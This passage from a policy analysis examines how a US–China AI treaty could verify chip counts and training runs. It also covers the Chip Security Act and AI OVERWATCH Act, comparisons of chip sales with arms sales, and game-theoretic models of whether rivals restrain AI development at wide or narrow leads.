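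An executive council would run the treaty. At first it would consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. Treaty members could normally buy chips from one another, but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. They would be stricter about chipmaking machines, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Even selling these machines to another member would need the consent of the whole council.

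Belfield's agreement mainly offers China chips, but Beijing has been restricting its companies' purchases of the American chips they can already get. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit the United States and China equally and give China a veto over the body that enforces the limits. Members could also keep running their existing AI models. China might find this more attractive, but Washington would have to stop its own companies from training better models. Scher and colleagues say neither government is worried enough to sign, and propose building up to the full treaty in stages.

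### Counting chips and finding out where they are

A treaty would need a list of chips. In Belfield's plan, each advanced chip gets a unique number at the factory, and companies report every transfer until the chip is destroyed. He thinks a basic registry could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. The registry would show who is supposed to have each chip, but not whether they still have it.

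No such registry exists yet. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They point out that BIS has records of what companies shipped, but few of what each data centre now holds. They rate the effectiveness of tracing chips through invoices and shipping papers as low, because sellers can forge documents and many small resellers handle the chips.

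The research group Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch AI has also identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

Location checks could show whether a chip is at its registered location. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer within a millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because the owner could have sent the signal on a detour.

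Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, though their rating isn't based on a test. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing one that will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The method can't track a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network. Owners might also use unusually fast private lines to make a distant chip seem closer, or hack the servers that query the chips.

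Physical inspection is the most familiar method, and Avellar and Grunewald consider it highly effective too. Inspectors compare serial numbers with the records, but this can fail if they don't test the machines. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors say the defendants had already sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors dummies with copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors could guard against this by switching on a sample of chips and verifying their identities electronically.

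In-person inspections are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider two cheaper substitutes. In a video inspection, staff carry a camera through the data centre and follow an inspector's unexpected instructions, although AI may be able to fake the footage. Alternatively, BIS could pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy. Nobody has tried this for export controls, but data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more wouldn't disrupt them much.

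All these checks assume that one government can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. A treaty would have to apply the checks to both countries' chips, because China would be very unlikely to agree to send chips to American embassies if American companies sent none to Chinese ones.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these checks. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* links it to a congressional report that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips.

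The last congressional leader who had to approve adding the act to the annual defence bill did so in early December, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several kinds of checks, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before an inspection they expected.

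In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to use its tracking software.

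The act would give engineers practice with tools a treaty needs, but it covers only exported chips. China would also want to count the much larger number that stay in the United States. Another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If Congress passes both, few of the first chips with Nvidia's built-in location check will go to China legally.

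### Who uses a chip, and for what

Before a sale, exporters already ask who the buyer is and who owns it. Avellar and Grunewald would have them also search ownership databases when a buyer looks risky, and rate such checks as moderately effective. The checks can expose a front company, but a careful smuggler may use one with a clean record, and they cannot detect what happens after delivery. These checks matter less for a treaty that caps everyone's training, because a forbidden training run would break it no matter who the user was.

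For a treaty like that, inspectors have to know what the chips are computing. Cloud providers can estimate how much work a customer has done by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the time. For example, 750 H100s at half speed perform about 10^24 operations in 31 days. A data centre within the limits of America's November rule could therefore break the draft treaty's cap in a month, because the rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, while the treaty would limit the total that goes into one model.

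Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as moderately effective, but nobody has yet used them to enforce export controls. A customer could divide the work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. The total also doesn't show whether the customer trained a new model or ran an old one.

Inspectors at the data centre could learn more about how the chips were being used. With 2025 methods, training a model required much more communication between chips than running one. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let a company run its models but not train large new ones. Inspectors could also rerun part of a computing job to check whether the operator had described it honestly.

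Devices on the chips might eventually make it possible to check them remotely. Scher and colleagues think devices that could withstand a hostile government are two to five years away. Until then, their draft agreement relies on inspectors who stay at the site, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors can't check adequately.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough for the chips in declared data centres, because inspectors could have the power cut off as a last resort. But they leave politics out of their analysis, and neither army would welcome the other side's inspectors. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at military sites, but admit that other members might find this unfair.

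### Finding undeclared data centres

A government that wanted to cheat would probably use chips it hadn't declared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including three 2025 surveys of verification methods, and found more material on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones. They consider finding hidden chips harder, and it gets harder as the sites get smaller.

Satellites can usually spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, which uses around 10 megawatts of power and needs unusually large cooling equipment. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

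How much this matters depends on the cap. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, while two of the other proposals set the limit at 10^27. If each H100 runs at half its peak speed, hidden sites would take the following times to reach each limit.

| Size of site | What outsiders might notice | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
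| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 630 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 23 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 H100s | A cooling plant too large for an ordinary building of that size | 2.3 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |

A site that satellites can barely detect could break the treaty over a weekend under the lower cap, but would need more than six years under the higher one, which would give inspectors, spies and whistleblowers time to find it. Existing methods could therefore support a loose cap much better than a strict one.

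A loose cap becomes less useful over time because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year, so after three years the cap would have to be 27 times lower to have the same effect. They would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, and enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and taking reports from whistleblowers.

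Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limiting measured capability instead, beginning with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that scores are hard to compare between models that divide text differently or learn from different data.

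### How chip sales affect the count

If a sales ban leads Chinese companies to buy from Huawei or from smugglers, it makes their chips harder to count. Nvidia knows how many chips it sells to a Chinese company and when it delivers them, and the US government can refuse to license the sale unless the chips have a location check. It has no such power over Huawei, and outsiders disagree about how many AI chips Huawei makes. Smuggled chips leave records too, but the records become unreliable once someone lies about where the chips are going.

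But selling chips helps only if they come with checks and replace chips that would be harder to count. Suppose Washington licensed 200,000 H200s with location checks, and Chinese companies therefore bought 200,000 fewer smuggled chips. Inspectors enforcing an agreement would have 200,000 fewer untracked chips to find. If the H200s had no checks and did not replace any smuggled chips, inspectors would have 200,000 more to find, enough to fill 20 sites of a size satellites can barely detect.

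The actual policy is closer to the second case. The January 2026 conditions include laboratory tests and customer screening but not location checks, so the record shows who first bought the chips but not where they are now. Few chips have gone to China under this policy, which limits the damage.

Old chips would also matter more under a treaty than they do in a race. In a race they lose value because competitors buy better ones, which is why Belfield thinks stockpiles don't stay useful for long. Under a fixed cap, a chip that can help exceed the limit today can still do so in three years, and better methods will make it more useful. For this reason, Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. They don't expect voluntary declarations to be enough, because each government would suspect the other of hiding chips.

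A treaty would be possible despite China's own chip industry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. If China joined, inspectors could therefore count new chips as they left the factories. Counting the chips that Chinese factories had already made would be much harder. China would also have less reason to join for access to foreign chips if it could make enough good ones itself.

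Chips that need regular permission to keep working would change the bargain more. Among other measures, Belfield suggests chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a valid electronic certificate. The United States could then sell chips to China and still disable them if China broke an agreement. Beijing worries about dependence, so it would be unlikely to fill its data centres with chips that Washington could switch off. Scher and colleagues would give that power to the treaty's council, but the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto the disabling of their own chips.

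### Whether China would sign and cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign an AI treaty gladly and then break it. They argue that American companies would mostly obey the treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. China is also behind, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing without waiting for an agreement.

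Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against a hostile government. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector counting equipment could not tell the difference. This is a good argument against treaties that forbid particular uses of AI, and the same difficulty arises with other goods that have both civilian and military uses. It is a weaker argument against a cap on training, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in one place or a few. Dodge and Hochberg rely on the same fact when they recommend withholding chips. They also admit that smugglers and cloud customers get around the present controls. Poor enforcement would undermine their policy as well as a treaty, but a failed treaty would do more harm, because the United States would have slowed down while China had not.

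Governments have designed verification for rivals who expect each other to cheat. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were so that they could verify three treaties. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch former missile factories for 13 years and weigh, and in some cases X-ray, the vehicles that left, without needing to enter the buildings. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power, heat and network traffic from outside, but Scher and colleagues think they would probably also need access to the chips.

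Inspection arrangements take time to develop. Soviet objections to inspections on Soviet territory held up arms control for years, and the first agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. Belfield notes that the IAEA existed for 13 years before it had its model agreement on inspections. Declaring data centres would also make them easier to attack in a crisis. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage, but military planners in either country might see it as a reason not to declare them.

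Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger point, that catching a cheat doesn't ensure anyone will act. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars but lacked the will to stop it, so better verification wouldn't have helped. A chip treaty comes with a penalty, because its members can stop selling chips to a country that breaks the rules. This would hurt China for as long as it needs foreign chips. But it would do little to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose allies help to make them, so Beijing would need some other way to respond if Washington cheated.

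## How selling a weapon differs from selling a general-purpose input

Both sides of the dispute over chip sales compare them to older kinds of trade. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei called the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Newswav. John Shelton, policy director of the conservative group Advancing American Freedom, likened AI chips to stealth fighters and hypersonic missiles in a Washington Examiner article, *AI chips are the new weapons of war*.

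Critics of the controls reply that AI chips are more like steel or oil, which armies need but which mostly go to civilians. Refusing to sell a rival F-35 fighters is expected, but cutting off its oil is a hostile act. The American oil embargo of 1941 helped persuade Japan's leaders to go to war. Supporters of the controls answer that governments routinely keep satellite parts and rocket components from their rivals, even though these have civilian uses.

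AI chips don't compare well to either weapons or general-purpose inputs such as oil and steel. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city soon after it arrives, but a chip does nothing until someone writes software for it, and most buyers want chips for chatbots and shopping sites. Oil and steel come from dozens of countries, so a buyer that loses one supplier can usually find another. But two American companies design most of the AI chips sold outside China, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough chips to replace theirs.

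### A bill to review chip sales like arms sales

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after President Trump allowed H200 sales. He said it would let Congress oversee chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025)). The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January. Mast told members that Nvidia could sell as many chips as it liked if they were only for war games on an Xbox, but that the bill was about "the future of military warfare" (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)).

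Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, explains the version that the committee passed:

- Before licensing chips of the H200's class for China, Russia, Iran or another country of concern, the Commerce Department would have to give two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice. Congress could block the sale with a joint resolution.
- The department would have to refuse every licence for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwells. It would also have to refuse any chip of the H200's class that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia couldn't design new products to fall just below the line.
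- Existing licences for these countries would end. The department could issue no new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead in AI, and the performance thresholds would stay fixed for at least 24 months after that.
- American cloud companies that met security standards could send chips to most other countries with fewer licences, as long as they kept ownership and control.

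The 30-day notice comes from the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed large weapons sales since 1976. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, but none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto them. Congress has more influence before the formal notice. The State Department shows planned sales to the committees in confidence and generally holds back a sale while a senior member objects. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, doubts that the same practice would develop for chips, because the bill's purpose is to constrain an administration that opposes it.

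The ban on Blackwells goes further than the arms law, which lets the president waive the review in an emergency. Under an arms-style review, a president negotiating with China could still offer H200s as part of a safety agreement after a month of public argument, but could not offer Blackwells until Congress changed the law or the thresholds came up for revision. Khawam sees a strong case for reviewing the best chips as well, rather than banning them, partly because a ban can stay in force after the reasons for it are gone.

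Senators introduced a companion bill on 30 April 2026, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). In July, congressional leaders prepared to add the act and two other export control bills to the Senate's defence bill. A Chinese embassy spokesman responded that Washington should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026)). By early December the act had passed the last stage before the final defence package. Eastland describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips and limits on remote access but doesn't mention the 30-day review, the part of the act that most resembles arms sales, so it is unclear whether the act still includes it.

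### Why states have limited some technologies and not others

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more exact way to compare chips with weapons. In 2023 they published a theory of why states have managed to limit some military technologies by agreement and not others, given that nearly all have civilian uses. Under any such agreement, each side has to learn enough about the other to catch it cheating, without revealing secrets of its own that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology determine how hard this is.

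Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions come from the same production process, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has guns and armour. A laboratory that grows microbes for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, so inspectors would have to go inside and look closely.

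Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses spread furthest. The more integrated a technology is, the more a government risks by letting inspectors in. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory may learn about many other military and commercial drones.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on all 24 technologies that, by their count, states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. They split a technology into separate episodes if it changed over time, which makes 29 episodes in all. Long-range rockets, for example, are split around 1970, when they became easier to tell apart.

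| Technology | Expected prospects for agreement | Episodes | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Best | 2 | US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles from the 1970s |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Modest, with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; no agreement on hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Modest, with restricted inspections or none | 16 | Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which relied on each country's own intelligence |
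| Hard to tell apart, many uses | Worst: a "dead zone" | 5 | No limits on cyber weapons or modern drones; a ban on biological weapons with serious verification problems |

Long-range missiles show how a change in technology can help negotiators. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger and still flew from well-known launch pads, while the military had moved its missiles into underground silos. American intelligence could now tell them apart from a distance, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

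Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the early space age, intelligence agencies could work out fairly easily what a satellite was for. By the 1970s, spacecraft could approach and dock with satellites, and one that could repair a satellite could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but by then satellites also served conventional forces and private companies. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much.

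The same two governments signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while making little progress in their talks on anti-satellite weapons, so hostility alone can't explain the difference. But in the 1980s the Reagan administration was also planning missile defences in space, which gave it another reason to avoid new limits there. Vaynman and Volpe followed written criteria when they classified each technology, but they already knew how the talks had ended. Their evidence makes the theory plausible but doesn't show how much technology matters compared with politics.

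### What the theory implies for AI chips

Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left means of production and components such as microprocessors out of their data. An AI chip is both a component of a computer and a tool for producing models, so their data don't test whether the theory applies to chips. They excluded such goods because a component can't serve as a weapon or weapon platform by itself. Including them would also have made the theory look better supported than it is, since no international agreement limits them. States may have had little to gain from limiting microprocessors, but that might not be true of AI chips, because a government that fears very powerful models would gain if its rival had less computing power to train them.

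In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control military AI will fail. They expect military and civilian systems to differ mainly in their code, which governments won't want to show each other because so much else depends on it. They suggest rules about behaviour instead of limits on what a state may possess. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is a modest example, since it concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons and doesn't limit anyone's AI. But other countries may discover a violation of such rules only after the damage is done.

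Those remarks are about AI systems rather than the hardware behind them. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies the theory separately to data, algorithms and computing power. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, concludes that outsiders will struggle to distinguish military from civilian uses of any of the three, but that computing power is the most promising place to try. But he notes that computers set aside for climate research could also simulate a war.

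The difficulty depends on whether an agreement limits how chips are used or how many there are. A ban on military use would put chips in the dead zone. The same H200 can switch from checking a bank's transactions to planning an air raid when its owner loads a different program. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to see the models and data inside the computers, which a large cloud provider holds for thousands of customers, possibly including government agencies. The January 2026 rule forbids military use of the H200s it lets exporters sell, but compliance depends mostly on promises from exporters and buyers.

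A limit on the number of chips, or on the size of a training run, avoids much of this difficulty because it applies to military and civilian users alike. Inspectors would have to recognise AI chips and large data centres, but they wouldn't need to know what the owner was using them for. This makes AI chips more like warships, which outsiders could recognise and the naval treaties limited by tonnage. But it isn't always clear what counts as an AI chip. Negotiators would have to decide, for instance, whether to include the weaker graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered from Nvidia in large numbers.

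The naval treaties did not restrict merchant ships, but a limit on AI chips would affect civilian companies. A high limit would affect only the few that train the largest models, and armed forces could still run existing models. Such a limit could therefore slow the development of very powerful models without doing much to restrict ordinary military AI. Governments worried mainly about drones and targeting software would need a different agreement that is much harder to verify.

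### What the Chinese military wants

Public evidence suggests that the Chinese military wants American chips, although Jensen Huang has repeatedly said it isn't interested in Nvidia's. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a study of thousands of public procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Bresnick works. Military units asked for AI that could steer unmanned vehicles, recognise targets, coordinate drone swarms, and combine battlefield data to advise commanders. They also sought American-designed chips, including some under export control. President Trump's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking American chips.

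The PLA can acquire these chips itself, probably through distributors, since Bresnick finds no sign that American companies supply it. It can also use models that civilian companies have trained on American chips. DeepSeek trains its models on American hardware, and its name appears repeatedly in the procurement documents. A buyer that keeps every promise about who uses its chips can therefore still help the PLA by publishing a good model.

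The documents show what military units asked for, but not what they received or how well it worked. Many requests were for small sums and short projects, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas. Public documents don't include secret purchases, and Bresnick doesn't estimate how many American chips the PLA has or how much worse it would do with Chinese ones. He notes that some uses, especially recognising objects in images, don't always need advanced chips. Stricter controls would slow some projects and leave others untouched, and he recommends that the Pentagon treat the controls as a way to gain time.

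The records Mast released in November 2026 cover nearly 900,000 chips approved for China. Companies had asked for 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of businesses with alleged military ties, accounted for 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had seriously reviewed the security risks, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

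But all four companies also have very large civilian businesses, and being on the list doesn't mean that a particular chip will be used for PLA work. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee that chip shipments had begun but were very small.

Nvidia doesn't always know where its chips end up. Huang told senators in December 2026 that smuggled chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A manufacturer that doesn't know who has its chips is unlikely to know what they are used to compute.

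The PLA may also need few chips for much of this work. A single server with eight H200s can run DeepSeek's V3 model, so a few hundred diverted chips could serve many military offices. Training a new model of that size takes far more chips. Export controls are therefore better suited to slowing the development of Chinese models than to keeping the PLA from using finished ones.

### Two arms sales that ended talks

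American arms sales have twice led China to break off arms control talks. After the 1991 Gulf War, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council began to discuss limits on weapons sales to the Middle East, where they were the main suppliers. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush, who was campaigning for re-election, announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China, which regards Taiwan as part of its territory, accused the United States of breaking a 1982 commitment to gradually reduce arms sales to the island. It stopped attending the Middle East talks, which soon lapsed.

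In November 2023, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first discussion of nuclear arms control in years. On 17 July 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry said it had suspended consultations on another round. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan. A month earlier, the State Department had approved selling Taiwan about $360 million worth of armed drones and related equipment.

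These cases show that China will give up talks on one subject because of an American trade decision on another. But in both, the weapons were for Taiwan, which might use them against China. The cases don't show how selling weapons to China itself would affect talks, and they are no precedent for selling chips to Alibaba. With the chip controls, Beijing is objecting to Washington's refusal to sell, not to a sale as it did with the F-16s.

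Beijing has so far treated a refusal to sell chips differently from a weapons sale, though critics of the controls could still argue that the two have the same effect because Beijing sees both as hostile. It agreed to an AI dialogue in 2026 while China still couldn't buy the best American chips, and the November rule didn't stop the Shenzhen summit. Taiwan probably matters more to Beijing than chips do.

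China may also have had other reasons to leave. In 1992 it was selling weapons to the Middle East and stood to lose business from limits on those sales. Before the 2024 break, American officials had complained that Beijing hadn't properly answered their proposals for reducing nuclear risks. The 2024 break was also not complete, since Xi agreed to the statement on AI and nuclear weapons just four months later.

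### One hundred missiles and 100,000 chips

Suppose a country could sell its rival either 100 ground-launched ballistic missiles with a range of 1,000 kilometres or 100,000 H200 AI chips. The same five questions apply to both hypothetical sales.

| Question | 100 missiles | 100,000 H200s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can the buyer use them for? | Attacking distant targets, or threatening to | Training and running models for almost any purpose |
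| Can outsiders see the use? | Partly: satellites can spot bases and test flights, but mobile launchers can hide | They can see a large data centre, but not what it computes |
| How soon do they matter? | Once crews have trained, and then for decades | Within months for companies; later for armed forces that still have to build a model into their systems |
| Can the seller withdraw them? | No, but it can withhold spare parts | No, but it can withhold newer chips |
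| Would a treaty count them? | Past treaties counted or banned such missiles | No existing treaty does, though some draft treaties would |

The missiles are weapons no matter who in the buyer's country owns them. The chips could matter militarily even if only 1 percent of them reached the armed forces and the rest stayed in civilian use. That 1 percent would be 1,000 chips, enough for 125 servers with eight H200s each. Finding them would mean checking every company that owned some of the other 99,000.

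The missiles create an immediate danger, and the seller's own forces might be among the targets. The chips give the seller more time to react and lose value faster in a race. But they could still run finished models, and a model trained on them could remain useful after the chips became obsolete.

Withholding supplies after a sale works slowly for both weapons and chips. The United States stopped sending Iran parts for its F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, yet Iran kept some of the jets flying for decades. A chip needs fewer spare parts than a fighter, so the seller's main threat is to refuse to sell the next generation. A government that wants to be able to take computing power back could rent it out instead of selling chips, but renting out missiles is hardly possible.

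Negotiators have precedents for missile treaties, but only proposals for treaties on chips. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union would have covered these missiles, because it banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require owners to declare any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The 100,000 H200s would exceed that threshold by a factor of more than 6,000.

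A treaty could also require the buyer to give up what it had bought. Scrapping 100 missiles would weaken its armed forces but hardly affect its economy, whereas switching off 100,000 chips could shut down services that companies and their customers rely on. A large chip sale could therefore make a later agreement more expensive for the buyer, even if every chip stayed in civilian hands. If the buyer's own factories eventually supplied the same number of chips, refusing to sell would only postpone that cost.

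## Whether restraint is likelier with a wide lead or near parity

Supporters of the chip controls expect China to accept limits on AI once it is far behind, while critics doubt that China would ever agree to stay in second place. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of how rivals bargain and race, which help show the assumptions behind each view.

### A race for a prize of 100

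Suppose two countries race to build very powerful AI, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Racing costs each of them 10 and carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each loses 200, whoever wins, so each can expect to lose another 20. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, its expected payoff from racing is 80 minus 30, or 50. The follower's is 20 minus 30, or −10. These are their reservation values, the least each will accept from a deal.

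If the leader and the follower agreed to develop the technology slowly, they could share the full 100 without the cost or danger of racing. Their reservation values add up to 40, so the deal creates a surplus of 60. If they split the surplus equally, the leader ends up with 80 and the follower with 20.

If the leader first sells the follower enough chips to make the odds even, each country can expect 50 minus 30, or 20, from racing. Their reservation values still add up to 40 and the surplus is still 60, so a deal is as possible as it was before. An equal split of the surplus now gives each country 50, which is 30 less for the leader than it would have got without the sale.

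The political scientist James Fearon proved a more general version of this about wars in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He supposed that country A would win a war against country B with probability p, and that the war would cost them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of what they were fighting over. Both then prefer peace if A's share lies between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. That range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> wide whatever the odds, except that a leader can't get more than the whole prize unless the follower pays it something extra. In the AI example each country's costs are 0.3, so the range is 0.6 wide at even odds. At odds of 80 to 20, the leader's share can lie between 0.5 and 1, so the range is 0.5 wide.

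Withholding chips makes the follower willing to accept less, as supporters of the controls say, but it also raises the leader's demands by the same amount.

### Equal and proportional limits

Negotiators can't always divide the gains as they like. Arms control agreements often set the same limit for everyone. In the example, a shared limit corresponds to an equal split of the gains, 50 for each country.

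| Leader's odds | Leader expects from racing | Follower expects from racing | Would both accept 50 each? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 to 50 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| 80 to 20 | 50 | −10 | The leader gains nothing |
| 90 to 10 | 60 | −20 | No, the leader refuses |

At 90 to 10, a deal is still possible if it preserves the existing ratio, because the leader then gets 90 and the follower 10, each 30 more than in a race. A common cap on the size of training runs would be closer to the equal split, since the follower could eventually reach the cap and draw level. A freeze on each country's stock of AI chips would be closer to the proportional deal. If Washington has a wide lead, it should therefore find the freeze more attractive, while Beijing would prefer the cap.

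Beliefs about the danger can matter more than the odds of winning. If both countries thought the chance of disaster was 20 percent, a leader with odds of 90 to 10 would expect 40 from racing and would accept an equal split. If neither believed in the disaster, the surplus from an agreement would shrink from 60 to 20, and a leader with odds of 80 to 20 would accept no less than 70. Both governments have so far dismissed calls to slow AI development. If their statements reflect what they believe, they probably see only a small surplus from an agreement.

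The countries may also disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 50, and nothing is left to gain from a deal. Governments can't easily correct this by talking because, as Fearon notes, each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate that strength. The problem is probably worse when the race is close, since both sides can then plausibly expect to win. This gives some support to McGuire's view that Beijing won't accept limits while it thinks it can catch up.

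### When the odds are changing

A follower that expects to catch up also has a reason to wait. At odds of 80 to 20, an equal split of the surplus gives it 20, but if it expects even odds next year, it can hope for 50 then. A leader that expects to pull further ahead has the same reason. If Washington believes Anthropic's forecast of a much longer lead by 2028, it should expect better terms then than now. Agreement is easiest when both governments expect the gap to stay roughly the same.

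Shifts in military power also make promises hard to keep. Fearon cites Germany before the First World War, whose leaders feared Russia's growing strength. Russia might have liked to reassure them by promising not to push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise wasn't worth making because nobody could have enforced it once Russia was stronger. Fearon argues that a declining country may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace terms it would then have to accept.

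Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down if the change in power from one round to the next is larger than the surplus from a deal. In the AI example, a shift from 80–20 odds to even odds raises the follower's reservation value by 30, while the surplus is 60. The follower's new minimum is 20, so the leader can keep up to 80. A lasting deal is therefore possible, since the leader would get only 50 by racing at once.

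But if neither country believes in the disaster, the surplus is only 20. The leader can expect 70 from racing now. After the shift, the follower won't accept less than 40, which leaves the leader at most 60. The leader therefore races immediately, although both countries would do better if they could commit to an 80 to 20 split.

This is an argument against letting China catch up in the middle of a negotiation, but it also applies to a growing American lead. McGuire wants to extend the lead to as much as two years before asking for much. While the lead grew, China would be the declining side and would have a reason to race harder, or to disrupt American development, before the gap became too wide. Beijing might be more willing to sign once it was far behind, but the period before that could be dangerous.

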